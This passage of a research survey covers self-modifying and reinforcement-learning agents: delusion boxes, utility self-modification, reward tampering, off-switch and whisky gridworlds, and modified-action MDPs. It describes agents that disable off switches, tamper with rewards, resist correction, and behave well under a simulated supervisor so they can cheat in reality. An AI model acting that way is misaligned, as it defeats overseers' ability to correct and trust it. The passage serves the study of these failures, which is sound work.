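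A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point each time it predicts its next observation correctly, is harder to tempt. A good predictor makes few mistakes in any reasonably simple environment, so accepting the offer would earn it few extra points. Ring and Orseau also describe a survival agent, which scores a point at each step only if its program is still the original one, so it refuses any change, whatever it is offered in return.

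### When the environment can rewrite the program

Ring and Orseau then give the agent a "delusion box", a device between the world and its sensors that it can program to show it any observations it likes. Most of their agents use it. A reinforcement-learning agent that earns 0.5 out of a possible 1 point per step without the box will switch to it by the time it is two-thirds confident that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent will use the box at much lower confidence, because the utility of reaching its goal halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes 20 steps and faking the observations takes 5, a probability of 1 in 33,000 that the box works is enough. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to show itself a sequence it can always predict correctly. Only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box, since it would learn nothing new about the world from it.

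So far these agents have faced no risk of loss. Suppose the agent's program is stored in the environment, which can now write to it as well as read it. At each step the agent proposes its next program, the environment determines which program is stored, and an infinitely fast outside computer runs that program. The agent is now mortal in the sense that the environment can replace it with a program that no longer pursues its aims.

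Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the reinforcement-learning agent's program can only be the original or a simpleton that always sets the delusion box to a reward of 0. The original sets the box to 1, so the agent gets full reward at exactly the steps when its program is intact. The survival agent scores at the same steps, so the two agents behave identically. A robot that can give itself full reward therefore has no reason to care about parcels, but it does have a reason to care about anyone who might change its program.

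The goal-seeking agent may look for a safe place before it uses the box, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to find one. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice. Using the box means replacing everything it sees with its own predictions, so it can't watch for danger, but if it keeps watching, it will get some predictions wrong. Even the pure survival agent can end up badly informed. If an action deletes its program for one step and then restores it, the agent eventually stops trying that action, so it never finds out if the action later becomes harmless or useful.

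The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, because it has to stay intelligent to keep learning, but survival alone adds nothing to its utility. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence, and it is the hardest of their agents to deceive. It is less clear that anybody would want one, since its utility function gives it no reason to deliver parcels or care what happens to the things it investigates. Their case is also mostly informal, with "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems, and the equivalence with the survival agent applies only to an agent that already knows its environment and has just two possible programs.

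### Three ways of valuing the future

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions also work towards it. A robot that wants to deliver parcels should therefore refuse to become a bottle collector, however good it would be at collecting bottles. This seems to conflict with the behaviour of the agents above, most of which are easy to corrupt. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) to find out when it works.

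In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other names the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. An agent that names the one it already has stays unchanged. Actions use names, such as the text of a program, because there are too many policies for actions to specify them all. The agent can make any change it can name, at any time, which gives it more power than real agents have.

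An agent in this position needs to settle two things before it can compare its options: which utility function will score the future, and which policy will be choosing the actions. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that settle them differently. Leaving out the histories on which each term depends, the value of an action *a* after a history *h* is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q(h\,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
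\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q(h\,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}+\gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q(h\,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here *u* is the utility function, γ the discount factor and *V* the value of everything after this step. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have afterwards. The ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present utility function, but it predicts that future as if it would keep following its present policy π. Dualistic agents such as AIXI make this mistake. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its new policy will do.

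A two-step example with invented figures shows how much they can differ. At step 1 the delivery robot has three options. It can take the ordinary road and deliver parcels worth 0.6. It can take a shortcut and deliver parcels worth 0.8, but the shortcut passes a strong magnet that will scramble its program so that it stands still at step 2. Or it can deliver nothing and type a command that changes its utility function to "always 1", after which it will have no reason to move. At step 2 only the ordinary road is open, and a working robot can again deliver parcels worth 0.6. There is no discounting.

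| Option at step 1 | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Shortcut past the magnet | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |
| Change utility to "always 1" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The hedonistic robot types the command, the ignorant robot drives past the magnet, and the realistic robot takes the road. The last column also gives the value of the parcels each option actually delivers.

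Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a hedonistic agent, changing its utility function to "always 1" is an optimal policy in every situation, whatever it does to the world in the meantime. They describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and, instead of a move, submits a command that sets its utility to 1. It then only has to prevent anyone from changing the setting back, which makes it a survival agent, although a hedonistic agent might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

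The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself. It assigns the same value to two actions that have the same effect on the world but install different programs, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

### What the realistic agent is guaranteed

Their main theorem concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal. For every later step *t* and every sequence of percepts the agent might receive,

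$$Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

The left side is the value of what the agent does at step *t*, after any changes it has made to itself. The right side is the value of what its original policy would have done in the same situation. The subscript 1 on each *Q* means that both values are calculated with the original utility function. The agent may have rewritten itself many times, perhaps to run faster, but none of the changes has made its actions worse by its original standards.

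The proof is by induction. Suppose today's policy is still optimal by the original standards, and one available action is to install a successor that would choose badly after one particular percept. Because the model gives every percept a nonzero probability, installing that successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original policy. An optimal policy does not take an action when a strictly better one is available, so tomorrow's policy is also optimal, and the same argument applies to each later day.

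Bill Hibbard had proved an earlier version, that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent's program unchanged. This is little reassurance, because the ignorant agent also has such a policy, alongside optimal policies that ruin the agent. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in this sense, however the agent breaks ties.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent optimises perfectly, already knows what each change would do to it, and can be changed only by its own actions. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. A successor may behave terribly in situations that should never arise, which would matter if a fault in the wheels caused one of them.

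Another assumption excludes the Simpleton Gambit. Everitt and colleagues assume "modification independence", which means that an agent's changes to itself can affect its utility and the percepts it expects only through the actions it goes on to take. An environment that reads the agent's program and rewards it for becoming a simpleton violates this assumption. If we apply the realistic formula to the gambit anyway, an agent whose utility function counts rewards accepts the offer, because the life of a highly rewarded simpleton is better by its present standards. Realistic valuation protects the agent from changes that its current utility function rates as worse, but some utility functions rate becoming a simpleton as better.

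Everitt and colleagues also list drawbacks of this protection. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned about human values, the agent will want to keep the first version. If they built in random exploration so that the agent would not get stuck with a false picture of the world, the agent has a reason to remove it, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

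### Small errors that grow

No real machine optimises perfectly, so Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine whether a nearly perfect one is nearly safe. They take the same model and give the agent one of four imperfections: it may choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. The agent's ability to modify itself does no extra harm in the last three cases, but in the first the harm can grow exponentially.

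Discounting explains the difference. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so that no future can be worth more than 10 points, and the robot's choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.01 points. Somebody offers it a program that will work perfectly until step 67 and then do nothing for ever. The robot would lose 10 points as measured at step 67, but only 10 × 0.9^66, or just under 0.01, as measured at step 1. That loss is within its margin of error, so it may accept the new program. If it had kept the old one, it would have made a new choice at step 67, when doing nothing would have meant losing the full 10 points.

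In general, if ε is the size of the error, the greatest possible loss measured at step *t* is

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term grows until it reaches the second, which is the most the agent can lose. With a discount factor of 0.9, the possible loss doubles about every seven steps. For a more patient agent with a factor of 0.99, it doubles about every 69 steps.

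The other imperfections can cause larger losses at first. With the same figures, an agent can lose up to 0.2 points from a wrong utility function and up to about 1.65 from wrong beliefs, but these limits are the same at every step. An agent that optimises perfectly on false beliefs will not adopt a program it considers worse, so it keeps making the same mistakes. By step 50, the imperfect optimiser's possible loss is larger than either.

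This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. The worst happens only if the robot comes across a program whose faults are all in the distant future. They also leave out the possibility that people will repair the agent. Still, faulty optimisation is the one imperfection that no real agent can avoid, and they show that combining it with any of the others does not remove the exponential growth.

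One response is to accept a change only with proof that it helps. The Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its program only if it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study a similar agent and show that it can justify minor changes to itself under certain assumptions about the outside world. Such an agent would turn down the program that fails at step 67, because it can't prove that a change is beneficial if the change carries even a tiny expected loss. It also runs into a logical difficulty when it has to trust its successors' proofs.

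### Corrupting the source of the reward

A proof that a rewrite increases expected utility offers little protection if the agent can increase its utility by cheating. Ring and Orseau point out that the Gödel machine's safeguards would not stop it from using the delusion box. The theorem about realistic agents has the same limitation. A chess program whose utility is the reward it receives will not change its utility function, but it may still reprogram the chessboard to report a win.

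An agent can also corrupt the source of its reward. The delivery robot gets its reward from the customer, who awards 100 points on opening the parcel but might also award them if the robot blocked the front door. Hutter had discussed this kind of corruption. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard proposes a way to prevent it in a new kind of agent that learns a model of its own calculations of future value.

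Such a self-model could help with one of the less realistic assumptions in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, that the agent knows how each action would change it. They name learning about such changes as an important next step, and an agent that can predict its own later calculations has at least part of what it needs to do this. But it might also learn from the same model that the values it calculates go up whenever the customer's ratings go up, including when the customer is frightened. Self-knowledge makes corruption easier to plan as well as to foresee, so the agent still needs a reason to refrain from it.

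*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* gives the reason by applying the realistic agent's principle to rewards. It describes a small game with rocks and diamonds in which some of the squares determine what earns reward. An ordinary learner may get more reward by tampering with those squares. The proposed agent reads the current reward function directly, which rewards collecting diamonds, and judges all its possible plans by that function. Tampering gains it nothing, because it scores even a plan that changes the reward function by the current one, so it heads for the diamond.

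The method requires engineers to tell the agent how to read its reward function. This is easy when the reward depends on a few squares in a game, but much harder when it depends on a customer's opinion. Yampolskiy's earlier survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes many proposals for keeping a machine's goals intact but concludes that the problem is unsolved for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

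### A game that requires rewriting

Omohundro's argument and the theorem both suggest that a sensible agent has no great need to change its program, except perhaps to make it faster. *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a forum post, describes a case where refusing to change is a mistake. In Botworld, a simulated world inhabited by robots, one robot will trade with another only if the other first rewrites its program so that it has to keep its side of the bargain. AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI, can't alter its source code, so it can't make the commitment and gets no trade.

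Suppose, with invented figures, that the delivery robot needs a spare part worth 5 points to it, priced at 2 points and payable after it receives the part. Once it has the part, it does better by not paying. The seller can read the robot's program, predicts that it won't pay, and refuses to sell, so the robot gets nothing. If the robot installs a program that always pays, the seller hands over the part and the robot ends up 3 points ahead.

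The robot was right, by its original standards, to rewrite itself, but the equation in the safety theorem no longer holds. After the part has arrived, the new program gives up 2 points that the original policy would have kept, so its action is worse by the original scoring. The theorem is still correct, because it assumes modification independence, and a seller who reads programs breaks that assumption. But the example limits what we can infer from the theorem about agents that deal with one another. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) make a similar point about goals in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that a highly capable AI might want to change its utility function to bargain, promise and threaten more effectively, or to hold out against blackmail, provided that others can at least partly observe that function.

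The obvious fix is to connect AIXItl's output to its source code, so that it too can rewrite itself. The post objects that the result would no longer be AIXItl. One reader replies in the comments that it would still be AIXItl on the first step, but would falsely believe that its outputs don't change its code. The reader still expects it to do very badly, because it starts without a good model of self-modification, and the program it replaces itself with would almost certainly be useless. The reader adds that any agent would have this problem if it started without detailed information about its environment, so the problem isn't specific to AIXI.

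The reader is right about learning. An agent that rewrites its own program by trial and error runs the same risk as one that pulls the unfamiliar levers, because most random changes would stop the program working and the agent could not try again. No agent can find a useful successor this way, whatever formula it uses to choose.

Telling the agent the rules might remove some of the difficulty, though it is unclear how much. As with the anvil, AIXI can't represent the real effect of a rewrite, but it does have hypotheses in which, after a certain action, the part arrives and the "keep the money" button stops working. If its prior gave those hypotheses enough weight, an AIXI connected to its own code could predict that the action was worth 3 points and take it, while believing that it had only broken a button. The post is still right that AIXItl as defined loses the game, because it has no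 such action. The post concludes only that nobody designed AIXI for studying self-modification, but that real agents may need to modify themselves for reasons other than becoming cleverer.

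## Whisky and gold: learners whose later actions are altered

An agent that can predict what a change to its program would do can compare making the change with staying as it is. Most machines that learn by trial and error can't predict this beforehand. They repeat a task thousands of times and adjust a table or a neural network in response to rewards. A single term in the adjustment rule can determine whether such a machine learns to avoid something that impairs it.

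### The flask on the way to the gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small game called "whisky and gold". The agent moves one cell at a time, left, right, up or down, on a grid six cells wide and three deep. It loses 1 point per move. Reaching the gold earns 50 points and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. On the way, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for a one-time bonus of 5 points. From then on, a random move replaces its chosen move 90% of the time. Because the random move sometimes matches the chosen one, about a third of the agent's moves still go in the direction it chose.

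In DeepMind's published code, *ai_safety_gridworlds*, the whisky flask is in the cell next to the start, on the straight line to the gold. The straight route takes four moves and would earn 5 + 50 − 4 = 51 points if the whisky didn't affect later moves. The route around the flask takes six moves and earns 44. People can also play, and the computer scrambles their key presses after the whisky.

After drinking, an agent trying to reach the gold needs about 32 more moves on average. The straight route is therefore worth only about 22 points, or slightly less because of the 100-step limit, so the agent should walk around the flask.

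### On-policy and off-policy learning

Two standard learning rules give different answers here. Both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*, which in this game means the agent's cell and whether it is drunk. After each move, the agent shifts its estimate a little towards a target, made up of the reward *r* it has just received and the estimated value of what comes next. With *s′* for the next state and γ for the discount factor, the targets are

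$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\\
\text{Sarsa:}\quad & r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\quad a' \text{ being the action the agent takes next}
\end{aligned}$$

Q-learning is an off-policy rule. It values an action as if the best available action will always follow, whatever the agent does in practice. Sarsa is on-policy, so it values an action by what the agent will in fact do next. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.)

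Suppose there is no discounting. The Q-learner moves erratically after drinking, but it still learns where each step leads. Stepping right from the cell beside the gold earns 50 − 1 = 49, even if the agent does so by accident. The best move from the cell before that is therefore worth 48, and the best move from the flask's cell is worth 47. Adding 5 points for the whisky and subtracting 1 for the first move gives 51, which is more than the 44 for walking around, so the agent drinks.

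The Sarsa learner averages over the moves it makes when drunk. From the flask's cell, it can expect 50 points minus about 32 for the moves, or 18. Drinking is then worth 18 + 5 − 1 = 22, so it walks around the flask.

The Q-learner correctly estimates what a sober agent could earn from the flask's cell, but any agent that reaches that cell will be drunk. More experience won't fix the mismatch, because the calculation ignores how drinking alters the agent's later actions. AIXI also assumes that it will choose the best actions later, while Self-AIXI, like Sarsa, evaluates actions by how it expects to behave.

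### The tests in 2017

Leike and colleagues tried the game on Rainbow, then a recent off-policy learner that used a neural network to estimate the values. Their other test agent, A2C, was on-policy, but it did not explore by making random moves at a set rate, so there was no such rate for the whisky to change. They therefore made an on-policy version of Rainbow by replacing Q-learning's target with Sarsa's. They trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The original Rainbow drank the whisky and scored lower, while the Sarsa version learned to avoid it.

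The result depended on how many steps of real rewards Rainbow added up before estimating the rest. Rainbow normally uses several steps, but Leike and colleagues reduced this to one because with three the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those three steps include some of the altered actions that follow drinking, so using them makes the learning rule partly on-policy.

The two learners' results were reversed in a second game from the same collection, the off-switch game. The agent's way to the goal passes through a cell where there is a 50% chance that a supervisor stops it for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by making a detour to press a button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow, the off-policy learner that had failed with the whisky, left it alone as intended. To get this result, the researchers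 had to alter Rainbow so that it learned from the action carried out instead of the one it had proposed.

### Actions that depend on the whole policy

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, treat both games as examples of one problem. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, starts from the usual description of a task, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. It adds an action-selection function:

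$$\dot{\pi}(a\mid s) := \mathcal{P}_A(a\mid \pi, s)$$

The right side is the probability that action *a* is carried out in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and call the resulting behaviour, written with a dot, the empirical policy. In an ordinary task the two are the same. In the original whisky game, 90% of a drunk agent's moves are random, with each of the four directions equally likely, so the function gives 0.1 × π(*a* | *s*) + 0.225.

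The function depends on the whole policy, so the interference can depend on what the agent would do in other situations. For example, a supervisor could run the policy in a simulator and stop the real agent if the simulated one misbehaves. This goes beyond the corruption in Wyeth's theorem, which depends only on the chosen action and the history so far. The model also covers worn motors and policies that engineers have compressed to fit a small chip.

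Langlois and Everitt compare four learning rules. Two are versions of Sarsa, because "the next action" is ambiguous when something can change it. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action for its target from the agent's own policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action carried out. The fourth rule, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, so it has no target that depends on the next action.

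| Learning rule | Next action in the target | What the rule aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | The best policy for a world without interference |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's policy | The best policy for a world without interference |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one carried out | A policy that allows for later interference but not for interference with the present action |
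| Evolution strategy | None | The best policy for the world with interference |

They prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values in the table's first two rows. This happens because neither target contains the action-selection function, so interference changes which experiences the agent has but not what it learns from each one. Virtual Sarsa comes to agree with Q-learning because, as its random exploration fades, its own policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

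Leike and colleagues had earlier attributed the difference to on-policy and off-policy learning, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still drinks the whisky. The difference depends on whether the target contains the action the agent selected or the one that was carried out.

The convergence proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and interference can make that impossible. Empirical Sarsa has a further problem, since the policy it is meant to learn may not exist. In Langlois and Everitt's example, action 1 is worth 2 points and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives 1 point and returns the agent to the same choice, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1, something changes the choice to action 2. As long as that probability is less than 1, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always choose it. Once it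 always does, action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the agent should switch to action 1, which makes action 3 the better choice again.

### A supervisor with a simulator

To separate the rules, Langlois and Everitt built a task in which the agent first chooses whether to work in reality or in a simulation. It gets the other one 10% of the time, so that it sees both. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In reality, honest work earns 2 points and exploiting the flaw earns 3. In the simulation, they earn 0 and 1. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

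Langlois and Everitt trained each agent 100 times, for ten million steps per run, and all 100 runs of a given learning rule led to the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task, including the 10% of misdirected choices.

| Learning rule | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
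| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and worked honestly would average 1.8. The first three agents behaved honestly at first because of how they broke ties, then learned to do worse. When the supervisor steps in, the Q-learner records a loss of 3 points for aborting and learns nothing bad about exploiting. It sometimes sees exploiting succeed, because the agent explores 10% of the time and so the simulated run passes inspection by chance about once in fifteen tries. The real agent then collects 3 points.

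Empirical Sarsa learns that choosing reality tends to end in an abort, so it chooses the unsupervised setting instead. But once in reality, it still tries to exploit the flaw, because it ignores interference with the action it is about to take.

The evolution strategy behaves well in the simulation so that the supervisor will let it cheat in reality. Nick Bostrom calls such behaviour a "treacherous turn". The evolution strategy needed far more training data than the other learners, but it earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learner may be preferable because it exploits the flaw openly, which alerts the supervisor.

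They then ran all four rules on the off-switch game and a smaller version of the whisky game, played on a four-by-two grid with drunken moves biased away from the gold. Their main text gives 100 million training steps, but their appendix gives ten million. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, although some runs of Virtual Sarsa were inconsistent on the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. No rule did what the designers wanted in both games.

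Empirical Sarsa's caution concerns only later actions, so it did not help in a further experiment where the agent made a single choice among three levers, worth 1, 0 and −1. The machinery favoured whichever levers the agent was least likely to choose. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the lever worth 1 and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the lever worth −1 and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, which adjusts its policy directly after each reward, averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt show that REINFORCE fits none of their categories and leave its exact behaviour to later work.

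### Resistance without a self-model

These agents ignore, anticipate or work to prevent interference, yet none has an explicit self-model. The Q-learner and the two Sarsa learners store one number for each pair of state and action, and the evolution strategy stores only its policy. Nothing in them represents the agent, the supervisor or the off switch as such. A robot that disables its off switch therefore may not know it has one. It may only have learned that episodes earn more reward after it steps on a certain cell.

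Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can resist interference. It can steer towards states with less interference, by hiding from the supervisor or pressing the button, or it can shape its policy so that the interference is not triggered, as the evolution strategy does in the simulation. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa give an agent no incentive to do either. Empirical Sarsa gives it an incentive to do only the first, and the evolution strategy gives it an incentive to do both. A forum summary with the same title as the paper, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, concludes that one can sometimes predict or design an agent's behaviour from its training rule alone, even if the agent has no internal causal model to inspect.

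A designer can also sometimes get the right behaviour in both games by changing what the agent records. If the Q-learner recorded the move it selected when drunk, instead of the move it made, it would treat the staggering as part of the environment, like a slippery floor, and learn to avoid the whisky. In the off-switch game, the designer would still record the actions carried out, which would keep the agent indifferent to the button. This works only if the interference depends solely on the state and what the policy does there, so it fails for the supervisor with the simulator. The designer must also decide in advance which interference is damage and which is legitimate control.

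Indifference to interference may be useful to the designer, but *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same model, points out that an agent generally does worse by ignoring what it knows about how its decisions may be overridden. A system that plans by reasoning about its situation might therefore lose the indifference that a simple rule like Q-learning provides.

### Larger systems

Two more recent studies are relevant to whether the distinction carries over to larger systems, but neither tests this directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) examines safety filters, which replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Engineers can treat such a filter as part of the environment or as the last stage of the agent's policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the two treatments have the same optimal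 values, so in principle both lead the agent to take the filter into account. The filter depends only on the current state and action, and the change of records works for the whisky under the same condition.

In practice, agents learn differently under the two treatments. If the filter limits a car's steering to 20 degrees, requests for 30 and 50 degrees have the same result, so the agent can't learn from the reward which request was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues found that this loss of information does more harm when the filter is treated as part of the policy, but that suitable corrections can make that version as good as the other or better. When the filter is treated as part of the environment, a common correction is to reduce the agent's reward in proportion to how far the filter moved its action. This penalty deliberately gives the agent a reason to avoid interference,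 which seems harmless as long as the agent can do so only by driving safely and not by tampering with the filter.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) interrupts seven AI models with shutdown requests during software engineering tasks. It measures whether they comply with these requests, not whether they try to prevent them. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant, although it would be doing much the same as the agent that presses the button in the off-switch game. The tests also cover only resistance in pursuit of goals the models receive in their instructions, so they don't show how a model would behave if it had learned a different goal in training. Because they compare finished models, they can't show whether a particular learning rule makes a large model ignore interruptions or work to prevent them.

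## What an agent can learn about itself without outside help

The learners in the whisky game had no self-model, so their designers had to foresee the damage. A more capable agent could examine itself and try to work out what has gone wrong. An agent can have the complete text of its program, and it can often predict its next choice, although no method of prediction works for every agent. But it can never learn everything about its present physical state without outside help.

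### A program that contains its own text

A program that contains its full text seems impossible, because the copy inside it would need a copy of its own, and so on for ever. The way out is to store part of the text and work out the rest. Here is a version in English:

*Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

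Anyone who obeys this instruction ends up writing the instruction itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. Take any task that a program can carry out on a program text that somebody gives it. Another program can then carry out the same task on its own text, without anybody supplying that text. In symbols, let *Q*(*p*, *y*) be the result of the task for the text *p* and some further input *y*. If *Q* is computable, there is a program *e* such that, for every *y*,

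$$e(y)=Q(e,y)$$

The proof constructs *e*. For any program *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the program that takes an input *y* and runs *x* on *x*'s own text together with *y*. Producing *s*(*x*) from *x* is simple text editing. Now let *v* be the program that, given *x* and *y*, computes *Q*(*s*(*x*), *y*), and let *e* be *s*(*v*). Then

$$e(y)=v(v,y)=Q(s(v),y)=Q(e,y)$$

There is no endless series of copies, because *e* stores only the text of *v* and rebuilds its own text from that.

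A delivery robot with a program of this kind could count its own lines of code or simulate its first million steps on an unfamiliar route. But it gets its text from how its engineers built it, not from inspecting itself. If radiation flips a bit in the part of the program that steers the wheels and leaves the stored text intact, the robot will still reconstruct the program its engineers wrote, which is no longer the one it is running. If it can also read its own memory chips, it can compare their contents with the reconstructed text and find the flipped bit, as long as the radiation hasn't damaged the part that does the comparing.

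An agent can have the full text of its program without knowing what the program will do, because of the halting problem. For example, a three-line program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture is easy to read, but finding out whether it stops requires settling the conjecture. A robot could therefore know every line of its planning routine and still not know whether the routine will finish.

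### Predicting one's own choice

If a contrarian robot at a fork in the road sees a card with a prediction of which way it will go, it does the opposite. It goes right if the card has "left" on it, and vice versa, so no prediction on the card can be correct. An onlooker who has also seen the card knows which way the robot will go, as long as the robot doesn't find out what the onlooker thinks.

A robot that knows its own program can do without the card. Let *P* be any program that reads the text of another program and predicts "left" or "right". By the recursion theorem, there is a robot program *D* that runs *P* on *D*'s own text and then turns the other way:

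$$D=\begin{cases}\text{right} & \text{if } P(D)=\text{left}\\ \text{left} & \text{if } P(D)=\text{right}\end{cases}$$

Either *P* is wrong about *D*, or it never gives an answer. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after a method Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. It shows that no predictor can be right about every program, and this limit applies to any predictor the robot might use on itself.

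More computing time helps an outsider here. If *D* has to turn after a million steps and the outsider's method takes two million, *D* has to turn before it can compute the method's answer. The outsider can then simulate *D* and predict the turn correctly. The robot can't predict its own choice this way, because it would have to choose before the forecast was finished.

Few agents have any reason to be contrarian. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels compares the two routes, finds that the safe one is better and takes it. The easiest way for such a robot to predict its choice is to start making it.

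An agent can react against forecasts without making all of them wrong. Suppose that when the robot predicts it will go left with probability *p*, its actual probability of going left is 0.9 − 0.6*p*. If it predicts 90%, the actual probability is only 36%, but a forecast of 56.25% is exactly right. At least one forecast is correct whenever the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. The contrarian robot has no correct forecast because it switches abruptly from left to right at some threshold. The reflective oracles described earlier solve this problem by answering at random at the threshold.

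The opposite kind of agent does whatever it predicts it will do, so "left" and "right" would both be correct forecasts. This agent is never wrong about what it will do, but its forecasts don't help it decide where to go.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, applied this reasoning to people in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is as mechanical as a clock. A scientist who knows the complete state of your brain calculates that you will have porridge for breakfast rather than prunes. If you came to believe this forecast, your brain would no longer be in the state the scientist used to calculate it. The forecast is correct for the onlookers, but you would be mistaken to think you had to accept it.

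The scientist could try to allow for the effect of telling you the forecast. MacKay warned that this might lead to endless corrections, since each one changes what you hear. But as the smooth example shows, there is sometimes a forecast that will be correct if you believe it. MacKay replied that you would not be wrong to disbelieve such a forecast either, because it describes your brain only as it would be if you believed it. A forecast that you are about to sneeze, by contrast, is correct whatever you think of it. MacKay used this difference to separate voluntary actions from involuntary ones.

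The argument shows why you can't treat your own decision as settled while you are making it. It is weaker as a defence of free will, because the onlookers still know about the porridge, and it doesn't show that you could have had the prunes. Later writers, including the philosopher Michael Scriven, drew a conclusion about physics instead. Even if the universe is completely deterministic, no part of it can correctly predict everything, because some of its predictions will cause their own failure. A prediction can do this without being announced. An insurer that refuses to cover a car after reading the driver's record reveals that it expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care.

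Self-AIXI and joint AIXI assign probabilities to their own actions rather than predicting them with certainty. This is often enough for an agent that does not try to contradict its own predictions.

### The recorder inside the system

The limits on self-prediction come from what an agent does with a forecast, but a different limit applies even to an agent that only observes. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem applies to classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they develop.

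The smallest interesting example has three bits. Two form a recorder and the third is the outside world, so the system has eight possible states, written here with the recorder's bits first. When the recorder reads 00, the system is in state 000 or 001. The recorder is the same in both states, so nothing in it can indicate which is the actual one. The same is true of the other three readings.

For a finite number of bits, counting is enough to show that an observer can't distinguish every state of the system it belongs to, just as four readings can't label eight states. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, gives roughly this explanation, that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the system. But many physical quantities vary continuously, and counting proves nothing about those.

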